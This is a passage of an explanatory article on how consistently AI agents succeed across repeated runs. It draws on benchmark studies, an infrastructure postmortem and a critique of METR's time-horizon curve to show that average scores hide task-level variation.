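success in at least one of *k* attempts = average over all tasks of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

success in all *k* attempts = average over all tasks of *p*^*k*

Researchers write the first as pass@*k* and the second as pass^*k*. With a single attempt, both equal the ordinary success rate.

| Measure | Model C | Model D |
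| --- | --- | --- |
| Success in one attempt | 60% | 60% |
| Success in at least one of eight | 60% | 99.9% |
| Success in all eight | 60% | 1.7% |

Model D is more useful when someone can easily check its answers, because three attempts at any task produce at least one good answer 94% of the time, while trying again never helps with Model C. Model C is safer when nobody checks the answers, because a firm can find out which 60 tasks it solves and use it only for those.

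The average success rate in the MIT survey is also 60%, but the survey has only one answer per model to each assignment, so it can't show whether its models are more like C or D. To find out, researchers would need several answers from each model to each assignment, and several people to score each answer, because different people might give equally good answers different scores.

### Always, sometimes or never

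Real models fall between C and D. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 480 tasks, with eight attempts per task. Investment bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote the tasks, which they estimated take a professional just under two hours on average. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest success rate, 24.0%. It solved 36.7% of the tasks at least once but only 13.4% all eight times. If its chance of success had been 24% on every task, it would have solved 89% at least once and practically none all eight times.

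Two other models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tied at 18.4%. Opus 4.5 solved more tasks every time (8.8% against 6.5%), but Gemini 3 Pro solved more at least once (37.3% against 34.0%), so Opus 4.5 was slightly more like Model C. These models were current in January 2026, and the best models now score above 70% on similar tests from the same company, Mercor.

Some of the inconsistency may come from grading errors. Gemini 3 Flash graded all the models' answers, including its own, against about four criteria per task. In a trial, it wrongly marked about 2% of met criteria as unmet. If such errors are random, a model that meets all four criteria on a task in each of eight attempts would still have almost a 50% chance of being marked as failing at least one. The true share of tasks solved every time could therefore be noticeably higher than the measured 13.4%.

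Automatic tests of computer code avoid most of this problem. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their setups ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. DeepSWE-preview, a small programming model, succeeded on 34.4% of attempts. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the problems at least once and 15.5% every time. The larger Devstral-2 succeeded on 63.5% of attempts. Over five attempts, it solved 76.2% of the problems at least once and 49.1% every time.

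Three smaller tests have similar results. *AgentLens* (2026) covers programming work, *ORAgentBench* (2026) covers planning and optimisation problems, and *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeated runs of Anthropic's Sonnet on 87 tasks. The table divides each set of tasks into those the model always, sometimes or never solved.

| Model | Source | Runs | Always | Sometimes | Never |
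| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Vidgen and colleagues | 8 | 13% | 23% | 63% |
| Devstral-2 | Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| DeepSWE-preview | Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 16% | 37% | 47% |
| GLM-5.1 | *AgentLens* | 5 | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| Sonnet | *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | 5 | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | *ORAgentBench* | 3 | 13% | 31% | 56% |

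Over five runs, Model D would solve 8% of tasks always, 91% sometimes and 1% never. The real models have far fewer mixed results, so much of their success and failure depends on the task. But mixed results are common enough to matter. Sonnet solved 24 tasks at least once and only 12 of them every time, so a single run could easily credit it with tasks it can't do reliably. (The share of mixed results grows with the number of runs, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.)

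### Steady totals and unsteady tasks

Across five runs, GLM-5.1's results varied on half the points in its test, but its overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 0.9. When a model fails some tasks it solved before and solves others it failed before, the changes mostly cancel out in the overall score.

*ComponentBench* (2026) tests how well models operate the buttons and menus of web pages. GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 48 tasks, about one in six, changed result between the runs. The totals don't show this because 24 tasks went from pass to fail and 24 went from fail to pass. Of the tasks the model passed in the first run, it passed 84% again in the second.

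Changes like these can occur even when researchers try to remove chance. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely word, so it should produce the same output every time. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of building websites, 113 of 980 tasks still had different results between two runs at zero temperature. On one project, the success rate fell from 30% to 0%.

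The remaining variation comes partly from rounding errors, which depend on the hardware and on how a server groups requests. A tiny difference can change one word, and everything the model writes after that depends on that word. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests work in business software, the same Qwen model earned 80% of the points for an expense claim in one run and 10% in another. The testers attribute such swings to early choices whose effects build up.

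This variation also makes models harder to compare. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single-run scores for one unchanged setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even on 500 problems, so a new release that scores two or three points higher may be no better. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites their estimate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs, and a one-point improvement about 36.

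Even the amount of variation is hard to measure. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports that Sonnet's scores varied on 25% of the full set of 87 tasks. In a separate set of runs with the same configuration on 50 of those tasks, they varied on 46%. At the 25% rate, a random selection of 50 tasks should have included about 13 that varied, but 23 did.

### Do stronger models vary more on long tasks?

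In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) studied how reliability changes with task duration. They tested ten open models (which anyone can download) on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, with four groups ranging from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two setups, one of which added a notebook for recording observations. That produced 23,392 completed runs.

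In the standard setup, the average success rate was 76.3% on the shortest tasks, 59.8% and 50.5% on the next two groups, and 52.1% on the longest. If we assume typical durations of three minutes for the shortest group and three hours for the longest, the slope is about −0.6, which is between the survey's slope and METR's.

How much scores fell on longer tasks depended on the type of work. Khanal and colleagues scored each task from 0 to 1, with partial credit for finished parts. From the shortest to the longest tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight actions from a model, while software tasks of the same duration need 15 to 25.

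A single model's success rate can differ widely between types of work. On tasks of at least half an hour, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 68% of the time in web research and 12% of the time in software, so its overall rate of 45% is a poor guide to either.

Khanal and colleagues also report that stronger models vary more on long tasks. For the four best models, the variance of success on tasks over 30 minutes was 2.4 to 2.6 times the variance on shorter tasks. For the other six, it was at most 1.26 times. They call a high ratio a sign of capability and advise choosing models that have both a high ratio and a high success rate on long tasks.

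But the ratio follows almost entirely from the average success rates. For a pass-or-fail result with pass rate *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest when *p* is 50% and shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 0% or 100%. The last column of the table applies this formula to the published averages.

| Model | Success, up to 30 minutes | Success, over 30 minutes | Published ratio | Ratio expected from the averages |
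| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

For all ten models, the expected ratio lies within the published confidence interval. Strong models have high ratios because their success rates fall from near 100% on short tasks towards 50% on long ones. Weak models' success rates start lower and fall towards 0%. A high ratio is no reason to prefer a model, since one that succeeded 99% of the time at every duration would have a ratio of only 1, while one that fell from 99% to 50% would have a ratio of 25.

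The ratio also doesn't measure consistency, because Khanal and colleagues define it by how success rates differ between tasks, not between runs. Model C's success rates are all either 0% or 100%, the widest possible spread for an average of 60%, but its results never change between runs. Model D's success rate is 60% on every task, so its true rates have no spread. The share of tasks completed in all three runs, at each task duration, would be a better test, but the study's main tables give only average success.

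In ORAgentBench, which sorts tasks by difficulty instead of duration, DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each task three times. It solved 18 easy tasks at least once and seven of those in all three runs. It solved 11 hard tasks at least once, but only one of those every time. On this test, a single success on a hard task was weak evidence that the model would succeed again. These are small numbers from one model, and other tests don't show the same pattern for every model.

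### Has consistency improved with newer models?

The broadest comparison of older and newer models is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 GAIA tasks, which require web searches and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service requests from the τ-bench test.

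Rabanser and colleagues illustrate why consistency matters with a customer-service agent that approves the same refund request three times out of five. Customers in identical situations would get different decisions, which could expose the company to legal claims.

Their consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)^2, where *p* is the share of successful runs. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Model C has an average of 1 and Model D an average of 0.04. (The team's first version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so it made models look less consistent than they were.)

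Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, gives consistency scores between 0.55 and 0.87 when averaged over both sets of tasks. With five runs per task, that means between 8% and 28% of tasks would change result from one run to the next. The team also combined consistency with other measures in an overall reliability score, and found that reliability had improved only a little over two years, mostly in customer service, while accuracy had risen steadily. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

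The consistency score also depends on accuracy, so this doesn't necessarily mean that developers have neglected consistency. The least accurate model in the tracker succeeded 17% of the time but had a consistency score of 0.80, because it reliably failed most tasks. Another model succeeded 50% of the time and scored 0.55 for consistency. As a weak model improves, it starts to succeed occasionally at tasks it used to always fail, which lowers its consistency score even though it has become more useful.

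The same effect may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models know more ways to approach a task, so their runs differ more.

They also agree that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, so consistency still needs its own measurement. The tracker's data support both points. The three models with the highest success rates, all between 79% and 80%, were also among the most consistent, with scores from 0.81 to 0.87. Among models with lower success rates, accuracy predicts consistency poorly.

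Inconsistent results would do less harm if models could identify their own failures. The team asked each model how confident it was after finishing a task, then compared successful attempts with failed ones. Depending on the model, the successful attempt received the higher confidence 54% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones, but on GAIA they are no better at identifying which attempts failed.

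### Wording and settings

Employees rarely phrase requests exactly like the tasks in a test. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to reword each task five ways without changing its meaning. Across the 15 models, accuracy on the reworded tasks was 76% to 96% of accuracy on the original ones.

Technical faults reduced accuracy less. When the models' tools were set to fail a fifth of the time, 12 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy. Rewording the request made the most difference on GAIA's open-ended tasks, where a slightly different reading can lead to a different web search and answer.

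These figures may overstate the effect of wording, because the researchers capped the ratio at 100%. If chance alone made a model do slightly worse on some sets of reworded tasks and slightly better on others, only the losses would count. Some of the rewritten versions may also have been less clear than the originals.

The setup around a model can matter more than the wording. In the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the programming problems with one set of tools and instructions, and 34.9% with another. That gap is many times larger than the differences between repeated runs. Temperature also mattered for some models. With the first setup, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% at its recommended temperature but 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2 scored about the same at both of its temperature settings.

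Extra help doesn't always improve results. In Khanal and colleagues' tests, the notebook didn't raise the average credit of any of the ten models on tasks over 30 minutes, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's from 0.85 to 0.71. They think writing and rereading notes used up steps and space the models needed for the task. Rabanser and colleagues found that models that reason at length before acting were generally more reliable than those that don't, but not significantly more consistent in customer service.

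A success rate therefore depends on the setup as well as the model. The survey's uniform setup makes its comparisons fair but leaves out this source of variation. In an office where people write their own instructions, results from one release would probably vary more than the survey's average suggests.

### Changes after release

Even with the same prompt and settings, a release can perform differently from one week to the next. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. These faults had made responses worse over the previous weeks, although the models themselves hadn't changed.

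From August 5, a fault at Anthropic sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts, which gave worse answers. A change on August 29 made this more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. On August 25, a second fault began inserting errors into some answers, such as Thai characters in English text. A third fault, from the same week, sometimes made the systems discard the most likely next word. It was especially hard to trace because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

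A fault that affects 0.8% of requests barely changes an average score. If Sonnet 4 normally succeeded 60% of the time and every misdirected request failed, its success rate would drop by about half a percentage point, much less than the variation between identical runs. Even in the worst hour, the rate could have fallen by no more than ten points.

The effect on individual users could be much larger. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some people had a long series of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected. The share of misdirected requests also depended on where customers bought access. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

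Anthropic's own tests failed to detect the decline that users were reporting. The company says this was because the tests were noisy and Claude often recovers from a single mistake. It has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also denied ever lowering quality because of high demand. A firm that runs a successful trial of a model in July may not get the same results in August, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

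### A possible cliff behind a smooth curve

A curve fitted to success rates across task lengths can also hide unevenness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon was 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post from December 2025, reports that in the data behind that figure, the model succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours and never on tasks of two to four hours.

METR's published 50% and 80% horizons for the model imply a slope of about −2.3. With that slope, the curve gives these success rates for tasks near the middle of each range:

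| Task duration | Fitted curve | Actual results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 hours | about 39% | about 60% |
| 2–4 hours | about 24% | 0% |

The actual results appear to drop sharply for tasks of about two hours, while the curve declines gradually through the same range. Someone who relied on the curve would underestimate the model on 90-minute tasks and overestimate it on three-hour ones.

However, only six tasks fell in the range from two to four hours. Suppose the model could reliably do 24% of all such tasks, as the curve implies, and none of the rest. About 19% of random selections of six would then contain no task it could do. Even if it could do 39%, it would fail all six in about 5% of selections. The results are therefore compatible with either a sudden drop or a smooth decline and an unlucky selection.

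The subject of the tasks may matter more than their length. Most of the six came from cybersecurity contests, in which participants break into a practice system. The post's author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on such work because it could be misused. If so, the model might have done well on three-hour tasks in other fields.

The post also questions how much the time horizon adds to average accuracy. Its author assumed the same steepness for every model and estimated their horizons from overall accuracy alone. The horizons still grew exponentially. With this method, two models that solved the same number of tasks would get the same horizon, even if one solved the short tasks and the other solved the long ones.

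A METR researcher, commenting in a personal capacity, replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, since it also appeared when he fitted a different one. He thinks the trend arises because the tasks' durations are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rise roughly linearly over time. Another commenter estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length and found a similar trend, though with wider margins of error. These replies support METR's estimate of the speed of progress, but they don't show that any one model's success rate declines smoothly as tasks get longer.

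In its January note, METR agrees that a more flexible curve, one that can bend in several places, would be better. The standard curve can't drop sharply at two hours and stay nearly flat on either side. But METR had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. With only six tasks in a range, a flexible curve would fit a chance drop as closely as a real one.
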